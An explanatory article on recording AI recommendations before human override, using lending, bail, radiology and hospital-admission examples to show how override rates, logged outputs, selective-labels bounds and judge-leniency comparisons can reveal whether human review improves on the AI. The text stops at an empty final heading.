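# Logging AI outputs before human override: which records exist and what they show about the value of human review

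## What is a pre-override record, and why keep one?

Banks, hospitals, courts and public offices use AI systems that make recommendations and leave the decision to a person. The recommendation may be a score, a flag, a suggested action or a drafted text. A pre-override record stores, for each case, what the system produced before anyone changed it and what the person then decided. If an organisation also records the later outcome, it can start to work out whether its reviewers improve on the system's recommendations or merely approve them.

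For example, a lender's scoring model estimates a 9% chance of default on an application for £12,000 and returns "refer", so the application goes to an underwriter. The underwriter sees that the applicant started a better-paid job last month, which the model's data did not yet include, and approves the loan. Two years later the borrower has repaid everything. If the lender stored only the approval, its records now show "approved, repaid", with nothing to distinguish the underwriter's good decision from a loan that the model recommended and the underwriter approved after a ten-second look. Had the borrower defaulted, the lender could not tell a bad override from a bad recommendation. Over 50,000 loans, it would know how its lending performs but not whether the results were due to the model or the staff.

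### The basic terms

The AI output is the recommendation, score, flag or draft the system produced, before anyone changed it. The final decision is what the responsible person decided, signed or filed. An override is a final decision that differs from the AI output, and the override rate is the share of cases with an override. An override is corrective if it replaces a wrong output with a right decision, and harmful if it does the reverse.

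Reviewers can do more than accept or reject an AI output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists what an air traffic controller can do with an AI recommendation: accept it, override it, modify it, ask a pilot or supervisor to verify it, temporarily switch off some AI functions, or escalate. A modification counts as an override here because it departs from the output, but the change may be tiny, and only a record with both versions shows its size. Verifying and escalating postpone the final decision.

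The meaning of "refer" in the loan example is also ambiguous. If the lender would refuse every "refer" that nobody reviewed, the underwriter's approval is an override. If "refer" only means "ask a person", there is nothing to override, so the lender has to compare the underwriter's decision with the 9% estimate and some cut-off instead. The lender should decide which meaning applies before counting anything.

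Finding out whether review adds value means comparing three ways of deciding: a person who sees no AI output (human-alone), the AI output applied unchanged (AI-alone), and a person who sees the output and then decides (human-with-AI). *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, shows how researchers usually obtain the three. The researchers observed staff deciding which families to investigate, with and without an algorithm's help, and estimated what the algorithm would have done by itself, because nobody had let it decide alone. Staff who saw the algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than the estimated algorithm-only rule, and the combination also improved on staff alone.

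Most deployments have less data than that experiment did. Their reviewers always see the AI output, so they record only human-with-AI decisions. Keeping the output also gives them AI-alone decisions with almost no extra work, since an analyst can see what would have happened if reviewers had always followed it. Human-alone decisions have to be collected separately, because an analyst can't tell from logs what a reviewer would have thought without seeing the output.

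### Relying on review without measuring it

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a primary way of reducing risk, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes, and chatbot companies pass much of the same job to their users by telling them to check the answers. In the UK, special rules for automated decisions apply only to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, according to *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. A firm's legal position can therefore depend on whether its human reviewer is meaningfully involved in the decision.

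Firms also rely on human reviewers. Of 700 AI-using businesses in the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, 84% reported at least some human input or checking, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported none. But when interviewers asked how the checking worked, only a few businesses described a specific procedure. Usually whoever had used the tool was responsible for checking the result. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a figure that only 2% of automated decision-making uses in UK finance were fully autonomous in 2024. These figures show that people are involved, but not how many errors they catch.

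Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a well-known reason to doubt that the number is high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this bias leads people to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. Researchers documented it in aviation and older, non-AI automation, and have since found it in AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis. In one experiment, described in the European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

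The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the reviewer is, so a hospital has to measure its own effect rather than rely on an experiment done elsewhere. The cleanest measure is the number of cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to a wrong AI output, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, calls negative consultations. Counting them requires the first judgement, the AI output, the final decision and some way of knowing the correct answer, but most organisations keep only the final decision.

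Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, though most of the research suggests that people cannot do so reliably. Green worries that the reviewer makes a bad algorithm look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. Marketing was no more careful five years later. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticizes online claims that a human "in the loop" automatically provides oversight and improves performance, which it says are so common that they dominate AI-generated search summaries.

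Critics most often cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This is a tough standard, because a doctor using an AI can do better than the doctor alone and still do worse than the AI alone. In that case, the AI helped the doctor, but the doctor's review did not improve the AI's results. An average over 106 studies also cannot establish whether review helps at a particular clinic or lender, especially since the child-protection experiment found that oversight did help. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with AI agents in companies, sensibly recommends measuring the success rate of review or stating openly that it is an assumption. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly recommends that organisations monitor the quality of overrides and check afterwards whether reviewers were able to change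 outcomes at all.

The European Union's dispatch defines "effective" oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that definition, a firm that discards the AI output cannot show that its oversight is effective, even if its staff are conscientious.

### The fields of a usable record

Ten fields are enough for most purposes. The entries in the middle column continue the loan example.

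| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Application 48213 | Joins the output, the decision and the outcome, which often sit in separate systems |
| Inputs | Income, debts and payment history at the moment of scoring | Lets an analyst recompute the output and compare similar cases |
| Model version | Scoring model 3.2, with its cut-offs | Separates a change in the model from a change in the reviewers |
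| AI output | "Refer", 9% chance of default | Supplies the AI-alone decision |
| What the reviewer saw | The word "refer", without the 9% | Shows what could have influenced the reviewer |
| Time | Output 10:02, file opened 14:31, decision 14:38 | Fixes the order of events and roughly how long the review took |
| Reviewer | Underwriter 17 | Reveals differences between people |
| Final decision | Approve £12,000 | Supplies the human-with-AI decision |
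| Reason | New job, confirmed by employer | Points to information that the model lacked |
| Later outcome | Repaid in full | Helps to tell corrective overrides from harmful ones |

A pre-override record needs a field for what the reviewer saw, though designers could easily leave it out. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a risk-scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment produced a recommendation for every arrestee, but the judge received it only in a random subset of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed the bail hearings in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and found that the judge departed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Many of those departures were not overrides, because the judge had never seen the recommendation. Showing it raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points. Without a record of who saw what, an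 analyst would combine the two groups and miss the system's influence.

The reasons reviewers record may be justifications more than causes of their decisions, because reviewers know a manager may read them. Forms also tend to require a reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the AI, which makes agreeing quicker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for a documented reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees.

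The outcome field is the most likely to stay empty, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. An applicant who is refused a loan, for example, can neither repay nor default on it. This is known as the selective labels problem.

### Storing the output or recomputing it

Could the organisation keep only the inputs and run the model again when somebody asks for the output?

If a system uses a fixed formula, its output can be recomputed later. The Public Safety Assessment computes its scores from a short list of facts about criminal history and age, and a deterministic rule combines the scores with other information, such as local resources, to recommend cash bail or release without a deposit. Anyone who has the formula and the inputs can reproduce the recommendation, even for hearings where the judge never saw it. But the inputs have to be the ones the system used on the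 day. A credit file changes from month to month, so a score computed from this year's file may differ from the one last year's underwriter read. Recomputing a recommendation also requires the original cut-offs, because the same score can lead to a different recommendation after a lender changes its threshold.

A machine-learning model's output can also be reproduced in principle, if the organisation still has that exact model and the software around it. Often it doesn't, because the supplier has retired the version or updated it without changing its name. The old output then can't be recovered unless somebody saved it.

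Generated text is harder to recreate later, because even an unchanged set-up can give different answers. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics five times. Each run used the same prompt and a temperature of zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from the choice of words. At least one run gave a different label for 5.42% of the questions, and on average 2.78% of labels differed between any two runs. If reviewers override 4% of outputs and an analyst works from a rerun, a 2.78% mismatch between the rerun and what the reviewers saw could create more than half as many false overrides as there are real ones. A drafted police report or clinical note has far more room to vary than a choice among 21 labels.

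The same experiment shows that entering "GPT-4o" in the model version field is not enough, and that the record should also include the prompt and settings. Yorke compared eight reasonable configurations, which differed in details such as the prompt's instructions and worked examples. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of questions received different labels depending on the configuration. A single rule for sending uncertain answers to a human would have flagged anywhere from 0.9% to 41.0% of the questions, so the configuration can determine which cases a reviewer sees.

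Yorke's project also unintentionally shows why it helps to keep original outputs. The original runs date from April 2026 and the repeats from September, and the calls used the provider's general model name instead of a dated version, so Yorke cannot separate the effect of the configuration from changes over the five months. Yorke also could not fully recover the April outputs, because the raw text was lost when the cloud environment that held it was deleted, leaving extracted labels and scores for eight of the 17 configurations. Yorke studies the stability of outputs and still ran into these problems, so a benefits office presumably could too.

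### Three kinds of log

Organisations that say they "log the AI" may mean quite different things.

An activity log records that someone used the tool, for example that underwriter 17 opened the scoring screen at 14:31. It is useful for security, billing and checking whether staff use the software. It contains neither the AI output nor the decision, so it can't be used to assess the value of review.

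An overrides-only log records only the cases in which the reviewer disagreed with the AI. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO explicitly asks organisations to log when a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. Elsewhere on the same page, it asks them to log human review decisions more generally, which comes closer to a full record. An overrides-only log is appealing because it is short and contains all the interesting cases, but it leaves out the cases in which the reviewer agreed, which are needed to calculate the override rate.

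Suppose a lender's log for one month holds 40 overrides, of which 30 later prove corrective and 10 harmful. The log doesn't show how many applications the underwriters reviewed, so the override rate could be 10% (of 400 applications) or 1% (of 4,000). The log also doesn't allow a fair comparison of two underwriters, because the one with more overrides may have handled more files, or harder ones.

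A lender that records only its overrides can still calculate how many errors human review prevented on balance, if it can establish which overrides were right. AI-alone and human-with-AI decisions differ only where somebody overrode the AI, so 30 corrections minus 10 new mistakes means 20 fewer errors than the AI would have made alone. But these 40 overrides don't give an error rate for either way of deciding, or show how many AI errors the underwriters missed. Finding the total number of decisions in another system would not be enough to work these out. Suppose the total is 4,000, so the underwriters agreed with the AI 3,960 times. If the AI was wrong in 5 of those cases, they caught 30 of its 35 errors. If it was wrong in 300, they caught only 30 of 330.

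A full record includes cases where the reviewer agreed with the system, as well as overrides. Auditors need both to calculate agreement rates like the one for VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the European Union's dispatch. That figure is ambiguous, because officers who rubber-stamp everything and officers who carefully check a very good system would both agree most of the time. To distinguish between them, auditors need to check how many of the agreements were wrong.

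A sample of the agreements is enough for this, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing one for rubber-stamping. The lender above could investigate a random one in twenty of its agreements, or 198 files, in depth. If 15 are wrong, its best estimate for the whole month is 300 wrong agreements, and it can use that figure to tell which of the two lenders it is.

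## What do the AI's output and the final decision show on their own?

Suppose for now that we eventually learn the right answer in every case, although in practice the decision often prevents this. Each yes/no decision then falls into one of four cells.

| | Reviewer keeps the output | Reviewer overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output right** | Correct acceptance | Harmful override |
| **AI output wrong** | Wrong acceptance | Corrective override |

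Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use the same cells under slightly different names. As in the lender's log of 40 overrides, only the overrides make the final decisions more or less accurate than the AI alone:

gain over AI-alone = corrective overrides − harmful overrides

Both terms are shares of all cases. Now write the override rate as r and the share of overrides that are corrective as p. Corrective overrides make up r × p of all cases and harmful ones r × (1 − p), so

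gain over AI-alone = r × (2p − 1)

Reviewers therefore beat the AI if more than half of their overrides are corrective. The override rate only determines how much they gain or lose.

The second formula works only for decisions with two options. A clerk who sorts complaints into ten categories can move a complaint from one wrong category to another, and that override neither fixes an error nor causes one. The first formula still holds, but the analyst has to count corrective and harmful overrides separately. For amounts, such as the size of a loan, the analyst needs to measure how far off each figure was.

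### Two offices with the same override rate

Two offices use the same AI on 1,000 cases each. At each office, the AI is wrong in 100 cases and reviewers override 60 of its outputs.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 880 | 865 |
| Wrong acceptances | 60 | 75 |
| Corrective overrides | 40 | 25 |
| Harmful overrides | 20 | 35 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 80 | 110 |
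| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Share of AI errors caught | 40% | 25% |

Office A gains 6% × (2 × 40/60 − 1), or 2 percentage points. Office B loses 1 point, so it would have done better without review. A manager who sees only the 6% override rate can't tell which office benefits from review. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that rate could leave anywhere from 40 final errors per 1,000 cases, if every override is corrective, to 160, if every override is harmful.

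The share of AI errors caught ranks the two offices correctly, but it doesn't show that Office B's reviewers do more harm than good. Their manager could truthfully report that staff catch a quarter of the AI's mistakes. Reviewers who overrode all 1,000 outputs would score 100% on this measure while making 900 new mistakes.

Office B's staff also did better than chance. Of the 60 outputs they overrode, 25 were wrong, compared with about 6 if they had picked 60 at random. They overrode 25% of the wrong outputs and 3.9% of the right ones, so they were 6.4 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. Because this AI's right outputs outnumber its wrong ones nine to one, they would have to be 9 times as likely to break even. Office A's staff were 18 times as likely.

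That bar rises as the AI improves. Suppose the supplier releases a new model that errs in only 10 cases per 1,000, and Office A's reviewers, just as careful as before, still override 40% of wrong outputs and 2.2% of right ones. They now fix 4 errors and create 22, leaving 28 errors instead of the AI's 10. Reviewers would probably adapt somewhat, but only after noticing that the model had improved.

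Schoeffer and colleagues use the same arithmetic to derive a limit on how often a person can override an AI without becoming less accurate than it. Corrective overrides can't outnumber the AI's errors, so once the override rate exceeds twice the AI's error rate, more than half of the overrides must be harmful. If an AI is right 90% of the time, anyone who overrides more than 20% of its outputs will be less accurate than the AI.

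They also worked out the cells for two published experiments. In one, by Liu and colleagues, a group of participants overrode 14.1% of the outputs of an AI that was 67.4% accurate. Corrective overrides made up 4.1% of all cases and harmful ones 10.0%, so accuracy fell to 61.5%. In the other, one of Schoeffer's own, participants who saw no explanations overrode 40.4% of outputs. Corrective overrides made up 21.4% of all cases and harmful ones 19.0%, so accuracy rose from 57.1% to 59.5%. This second AI was only slightly more accurate than chance, which left more errors to correct.

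In a small sample, a reviewer can beat the AI by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if 3 of 10 outputs are wrong and a reviewer overrides 3 at random, the reviewer will beat the AI 18.3% of the time. An office can check whether chance could explain its own figures by treating each override as a coin toss, because overrides that bring no gain on average are equally likely to be corrective or harmful. Sixty tosses split 40–20 or more unevenly a little over 1% of the time, so Office A's improvement is probably real. They split 35–25 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time, so Office B may just have been unlucky.

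### When one kind of error costs more

Accuracy weights every error equally, but some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the two offices read scans, and a missed tumour does ten times as much harm as a needless follow-up test. Suppose Office A's overrides all change a "yes" to a "no", while Office B's all change a "no" to a "yes". Office A then cancels 40 needless tests but dismisses 20 tumours that the AI had found, a net harm equal to 160 needless tests. Office B finds 25 tumours that the AI had missed but adds 35 needless tests, a net benefit equal to avoiding 215 needless tests. Human review is therefore worth keeping only in Office B, even though Office B makes more errors.

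Analysts should therefore count overrides in each direction separately. If a wrong "no" is ten times as harmful as a wrong "yes", turning "no" into "yes" does more good than harm when more than 1 in 11 such overrides is corrective, but turning "yes" into "no" does so only when more than 10 in 11 are. Analysts should set this ratio before looking at the results, because someone who chooses it afterwards can make a wide range of reviewers look good.

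Some benefits of review don't appear in error counts. In the child-protection experiment *Better Together?*, relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided staff chose to investigate.

### Reading override rates without outcomes

Many organisations wait years for outcomes or never get them. In the meantime they can break the override rate down and look for patterns.

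Breaking the override rate down by case type often reveals more than the overall rate. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which covers recruitment tools, describes a manager who is trained to review every candidate's score but concentrates on those the tool marks green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those red rejections as solely automated decisions. If this manager overrode 20 of 100 green scores and none of 400 red ones, the overall override rate would be 4%, which could look acceptable even though four-fifths of the candidates had no real review.

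Comparing reviewers' override rates is useful if they get similar files, ideally assigned at random. If one underwriter overrides 2% of outputs and another overrides 12%, either the second is making many harmful overrides or the first is missing many errors, though the rates don't show which. It also helps to check whether reviewers override outputs more often for some groups of people. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a finding by Stevenson and Doleac that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's advice in sentencing. A lender could look for similar patterns without waiting to see which loans default.

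Attentive reviewers should probably override more often when the model is less confident. An override rate that stays the same at every confidence level suggests that they ignore the confidence figure or never see it. But distrusting uncertain outputs isn't enough to improve on them. If a well-calibrated model is 60% sure of its answers in some group of cases, a reviewer who overrides all of them will be wrong 60% of the time. To do better than the model, the reviewer has to pick out the wrong answers using information that the confidence figure doesn't reflect.

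Review time is better evidence of bad review than of good review. If a file takes three minutes to read and a reviewer closed 200 of them after ten seconds each, the reviewer did not read them. But if a file stayed open for an hour, the reviewer may have been away from the desk.

A high override rate is as suspect as a low one. *Man and machine* describes several studies in which people often overrode AI recommendations, but reports that only a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says that a high correction rate isn't necessarily desirable and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

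Researchers haven't settled on good measures of reliance either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither rate shows whether people were right to agree or to change their answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so their results are weak evidence of how a loan officer or radiologist would behave.

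### Does a very low override rate prove rubber-stamping?

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, states that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says".

An unbroken run of accepted outputs can be evidence that a reviewer is missing errors, depending partly on the number of cases and the AI's error rate. If the AI errs once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer has handled 500, there is a 61% chance that none contained an error. If the AI errs in 10% of cases and the reviewer has accepted 1,000 outputs in a row, the reviewer has accepted about 100 errors.

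Even then, the reviewer may have read every file. Many AI errors are predictions that turn out wrong for reasons nobody could have found in the file, as when a borrower who looked safe loses their job a year after getting the loan. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a conscientious reviewer should never override the AI unless they find a case where it is more likely wrong than right.

A low override rate does limit the benefit of review, because the gain in accuracy can't exceed that rate. Reviewers who override 0.5% of outputs prevent at most 5 errors per 1,000 cases, and those who override nothing prevent none. An organisation that pays people to check every case should know this limit, whether or not the reviewers are rubber-stamping.

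The ICO took a more careful position in 2019. It wanted firms to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and also cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Planting errors is one way to test whether reviewers assess the outputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends mixing known faults into the reviewer's work and tracking how many the reviewer catches, and the ICO's audit toolkit suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. If a reviewer accepts 30 out of 30 blatantly wrong outputs, an auditor can conclude without outcome data that the review isn't working. A good score is weaker evidence that it is working, because planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

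Some reviewers may also notice an error and not correct it. The European Data Protection Supervisor says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may not intervene because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. More training in spotting errors would do little to help these reviewers intervene.

### Testing whether experts know something the algorithm doesn't

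To improve on an AI, a reviewer has to add something its output lacks, such as a conversation with the applicant or a better reading of the same file. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* warns that review may not be meaningful if reviewers can use only the data the AI used. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a statistical test of whether experts' decisions contain extra information.

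They start by assuming that the experts have none. In that case, among people who look identical to the algorithm, the experts' decisions should be unrelated to the outcomes. (In statistical terms, decision and outcome are independent, conditional on the algorithm's inputs.) Exchanging the decisions on two such people should then make no systematic difference. The test has five steps:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
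2. Count the errors in the experts' actual decisions across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each case gets the decision the expert made about its twin. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 1,000.
5. Calculate how often the shuffled decisions had fewer errors than the real ones, settling ties at random. If this almost never happens, the experts probably knew something that the inputs don't contain.

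Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk calculated from nine facts about the patient, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. Emergency doctors decided whether to admit each patient. The researchers judged that patients should have been admitted if they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days.

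Among 500 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made the results worse in 21 pairs and better in 2. In the other 477 it made no difference, because the two decisions or the two outcomes were the same. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, the 23 pairs where swapping changed the results should have split roughly evenly, and a split this lopsided would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. With only 100 pairs the split was 5 to 1, which isn't conclusive. The doctors may have known whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and aren't included in the score.

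These doctors were right 55% of the time, because they admitted 86% of patients when only about 42% turned out to need it. Admitting everyone who scores above 7 would be right 79% of the time, but it would send home 27% of the patients who need a hospital, compared with about 1% for the doctors. Admitting everyone who scores above 1 is a fairer comparison, because it would miss only about 2% of those patients. That rule is right 60% of the time, so the score arguably still does slightly better than the doctors, even though they have information it lacks.

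An organisation with pre-override records can run the test with the AI output in place of the inputs, a special case that Alur and colleagues mention. A lender would pair applicants with the same estimated risk and check whether the underwriters' decisions separated good borrowers from bad. It would also need outcomes for the applicants it refused. Using the output avoids the difficulty of finding near-identical pairs when the inputs are complicated. However, decisions can still change outcomes, a problem that Alur and colleagues acknowledge. For example, admitting a patient may prevent the death that would have shown the admission was necessary.

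Passing the test also doesn't mean that overrides help. If the AI errs equally often on its "yes" and "no" outputs, Office B would pass easily even though it makes 10 more errors than the AI. Its reviewers' opinions might be more valuable as an input to the model than as the final decision.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much people could add to an AI's output. It uses an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how AI outputs and human judgements relate to outcomes. The value of the human information is how much better this decision-maker does with both the output and the judgement than with the output alone. Using blood tests as the right answer, the study found that radiologists' written reports added information to all five chest X-ray models tested, and that each model added information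 to the reports.

People don't always use the useful information they have. Guo and colleagues also analysed an experiment in which 5,524 participants judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions captured about 65% of the total possible information value, and unaided human judgements captured about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions before deciding, their judgements captured only about 30%.

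Theoretical work helps explain when a second opinion is worth having. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that an accurate AI may add almost nothing for an expert who already has the same information, and the same logic applies to a reviewer checking an AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) identifies the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's as a key factor. If the AI tends to err where the person doesn't, the person can adopt strategies that guarantee an improvement. So a less accurate reviewer whose mistakes differ from the AI's may be more useful than a more accurate one who makes the same mistakes as the AI.

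*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two ways of losing value, which need different remedies. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they may fail to tell its good advice from its bad. Office B could eliminate its loss immediately by overriding nothing, but to do better than the AI, its staff would have to choose better which outputs to override.

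### The reviewer without the AI

These methods compare human-with-AI decisions with AI-alone decisions, but not with human-alone decisions. Office B made 110 errors with the AI's help. Its log can't show whether its staff would have made 200 errors without the AI, in which case it helps them a great deal, or 90, in which case they would do better without it.

Recording each person's first judgement as well splits each of the four cells in two, giving the eight patterns that Raees and Papangelis set out. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer whether a person relied on the AI if their first judgement already agreed with it. This is the case in four of the eight patterns, while the AI's influence is visible in the other four.

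## What would have happened under the decision not taken?

To count corrective and harmful overrides, an analyst must know the right answer in each case, but the final decision often prevents anyone from learning it. For example, suppose an AI used in bail hearings recommends release or detention for 1,000 defendants awaiting trial. A judge reads each recommendation and decides, and the court later sees which of the released defendants fail to appear.

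| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommends release (700)** | 650, of whom 65 fail to appear | 50, outcome unknown |
| **AI recommends detention (300)** | 100, of whom 30 fail to appear | 200, outcome unknown |

The AI alone would have released all 700 people in the top row. Of the 650 whom the judge also released, 65 failed to appear. The judge kept the other 50 in jail, so nobody knows whether they would have appeared. If all 50 had appeared, there would have been 65 failures under the AI alone, or 9.3% of the 700. If none had appeared, there would have been 115, or 16.4%.

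Statisticians say that each defendant has two potential outcomes, one under release and one under detention. Researchers can only ever observe the one that follows the judge's decision. The selective labels problem takes its name from machine learning, where the known outcome of a case is its "label".

The AI's "release" recommendations failed in 10% of the cases the judge picked (65 of 650), but that rate may not hold once the other 50 are included. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological prognosis, warns that testing a model only on cases like these 650 can give a biased estimate of its performance.

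The 100 people whom the judge released against the AI's advice are much easier to assess. Seventy came to court, so detaining them would have been needless and the override was corrective. Thirty didn't, so the override was harmful. (This counts a needless detention and a missed hearing as equally bad.)

An organisation can therefore check an override directly only if the reviewer allowed something the AI would have stopped. When an underwriter approves a loan against the AI's advice, the lender finds out whether the borrower repays, but it never finds out after a refusal. A hospital gets a result when a doctor orders a test the AI classed as unnecessary, but not when the doctor skips one the AI recommended.

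This probably also skews what reviewers learn. Underwriters find out about their bad approvals when the loans default, but not about the good customers they refused, who borrow elsewhere. A manager who judges underwriters by their visible mistakes will push them towards refusing more people.

Detention keeps the example simple because it makes failing to appear impossible, whereas people can pay cash bail and still not turn up. Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish defendants who would misbehave only if released without bail, those who would misbehave either way and those who would behave either way. Their method uses only what each person would do if released without bail, so it counts demanding bail from someone who would misbehave either way as a correct decision, even though the bail doesn't change that person's behaviour. Separating the three groups would require stronger assumptions.

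### Worst-case bounds

The range from 65 to 115 failures is a worst-case bound. It assumes nothing about the 50 detained people, so it holds whether the judge's reasons for detaining them were good or bad. Expressed as a failure rate, the range is 7.1 percentage points wide, which equals the share of "release" recommendations that the judge overrode. If the judge had detained only 7 of the 700, the range would be 1 point wide, and the court would know the AI-alone failure rate closely enough for most purposes.

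It is harder to know whether the judge improved on the AI. On the 100 people released against the AI's advice, the judge corrected 70 errors and made 30 new ones, for 40 fewer errors than the AI would have made. On the 50 detained against its advice, the judge made anywhere from 50 fewer errors to 50 more. Overall, the judge made between 90 fewer errors and 10 more. The 200 people whom both would have detained don't affect the comparison. If only 20 of the 100 released had failed to appear, the judge would have made fewer errors than the AI even in the worst case.

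The same arithmetic gives a break-even point of 10%, meaning that the judge beats the AI if more than 5 of the 50 detained people would have failed to appear. The failure rate among the 650 people whom the AI and the judge both released was also 10%. Anyone who believes that the judge detained people who were at least slightly riskier than those 650 should therefore conclude that review helped. Reporting the break-even point is often more honest than reporting a single estimate that relies on an unstated guess.

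Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to tighten such bounds when a court shows the recommendation in a random share of cases, as in the Dane County trial. Random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike, so researchers can use failures in one group to learn about the other. Suppose that judges who did not see the recommendations released more of a comparable 700 people, and 80 of them failed to appear. The AI alone would then have had at least 80 failures, allowing for chance, rather than 65. Their method can bound the difference between the AI's error rate and the judge's, even though it can't establish either rate.

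### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. The lenient judges' records therefore include outcomes for the kind of people strict judges detain.

Suppose a second judge hears a comparable group of 700 people whom the AI would release and detains only 10 of them. Of the 690 released, 72 fail to appear. Releasing everyone would therefore have led to between 72 and 82 failures, a range of 10 instead of 50. The first judge saw 65 failures, which implies that between 7 and 17 of the 50 people detained would have failed to appear. At least 33 of those detentions were needless. But even the low end of that range is above the break-even point of 5, so the first judge still made between 4 and 24 fewer errors than the AI.

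A judge who followed every "release" recommendation would eliminate the range. Reviewers who accept the AI's recommendations therefore supply the missing outcomes for colleagues who override them. But two equally risky groups of 700 could easily differ by ten failures through chance alone, so a real study needs thousands of cases per reviewer or per group of reviewers.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, turned this idea into a method called contraction, which compares an algorithm with human decision-makers at the same level of strictness. It works roughly as follows:

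1. Take the most lenient judge. Say this judge hears 1,000 defendants and releases 900, of whom 108 fail to appear.
2. Take a stricter judge, who hears 1,000 comparable defendants and releases 800, of whom 88 fail to appear.
3. Have the algorithm rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, and pretend to detain the riskiest 100.
4. Count the failures among the remaining 800. If 40 of the riskiest 100 failed to appear, 68 failures remain.

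The strict judge's additional 100 detentions prevented 20 failures, while the algorithm's would have prevented 40. This calculation uses only observed outcomes, and it works even if the judges noticed things in court that nobody recorded. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

Contraction lets the algorithm detain people whom the lenient judge released, but not release anyone whom that judge detained, because their outcomes are missing. The result therefore describes the lenient judge and the algorithm combined, which isn't quite AI-alone. It also can't show what would happen if the court released more people than its most lenient judge does. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic.

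All leniency methods require cases to reach reviewers at random, or as good as random. If a bank sends difficult applications to its most experienced underwriter, that underwriter will look strict because the applications are worse. Analysts can check for this by testing whether lenient and strict reviewers' cases differ in recorded features. Even with random assignment, a lenient judge may order more monitoring, so the people they release behave better than they would have under another judge.

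Some versions also assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would. This can fail if, for example, one judge is lenient about drugs and harsh about theft, while another is the reverse. Other versions extrapolate from real judges to a hypothetical one who releases everyone. The estimate then depends on the curve the analyst chooses, especially if no real judge comes close to releasing everyone.

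Angelova, Dobbie and Yang have used differences between judges to study overrides of bail recommendations. In other settings, the main obstacle to using these methods is often organisational. A clinic with one radiologist can't use them, but a lender with 30 underwriters could randomly assign its files at almost no cost.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

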